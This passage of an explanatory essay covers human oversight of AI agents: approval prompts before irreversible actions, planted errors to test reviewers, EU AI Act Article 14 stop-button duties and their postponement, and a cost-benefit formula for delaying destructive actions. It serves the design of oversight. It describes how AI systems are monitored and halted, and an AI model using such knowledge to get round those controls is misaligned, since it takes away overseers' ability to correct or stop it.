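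Asking for approval only at irreversible steps is therefore sensible, but the design still needs a direct test. It should work better if the prompt states the consequence, such as "this will permanently delete the live database", and if an automated check also runs. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a suggestion that companies could keep reviewers alert by planting errors in an AI system's work and tracking whether reviewers find them. This resembles the NTSB's idea of having a pilot make deliberate errors in a simulator. The article also warns that checking can take more time than the agent saves. In its example, an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person takes 11 hours to verify them.

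### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts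 on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

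Article 14 requires effective oversight, which gives developers a good reason to delay actions that would otherwise finish before anyone could press a stop button, although it does not prescribe a delay. A general coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so its users would depend on safeguards that companies choose to provide.

### When waiting is dangerous

One objection to delays is that they remove the benefit of acting quickly. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in half a second. If automatic braking waited for the driver's approval, the car might hit the obstacle first.

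That is a good reason not to delay emergency braking, but it does not apply to every automated action. A delay is worthwhile on average when

**chance of an error × chance that someone cancels it in time × harm avoided > cost of waiting**

Suppose one database deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, someone would cancel half of those mistakes in time, and each loss would cost $1 million. A two-day delay would then save an average of $500 per deletion, probably far more than the cost of storing the data for those two days. In collision avoidance, however, waiting may cause the collision. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast, which would leave most of an agent's work at full speed.

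Some urgent tasks can be split into a step that must happen immediately and one that can wait. If someone steals an encryption key, its owner needs to disable it immediately but can delete it later. AWS advises customers who are unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead, because they can re-enable it. Similarly, an exchange can halt trading immediately, and people can decide later which trades to cancel.

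Delays and approvals do not work when an urgent action is irreversible. A car that swerves to avoid a pedestrian may hit someone else, but a pause or an approval prompt would leave no time to avoid the pedestrian. For actions like this, designers have to set the limits and test the system before anyone drives the car.
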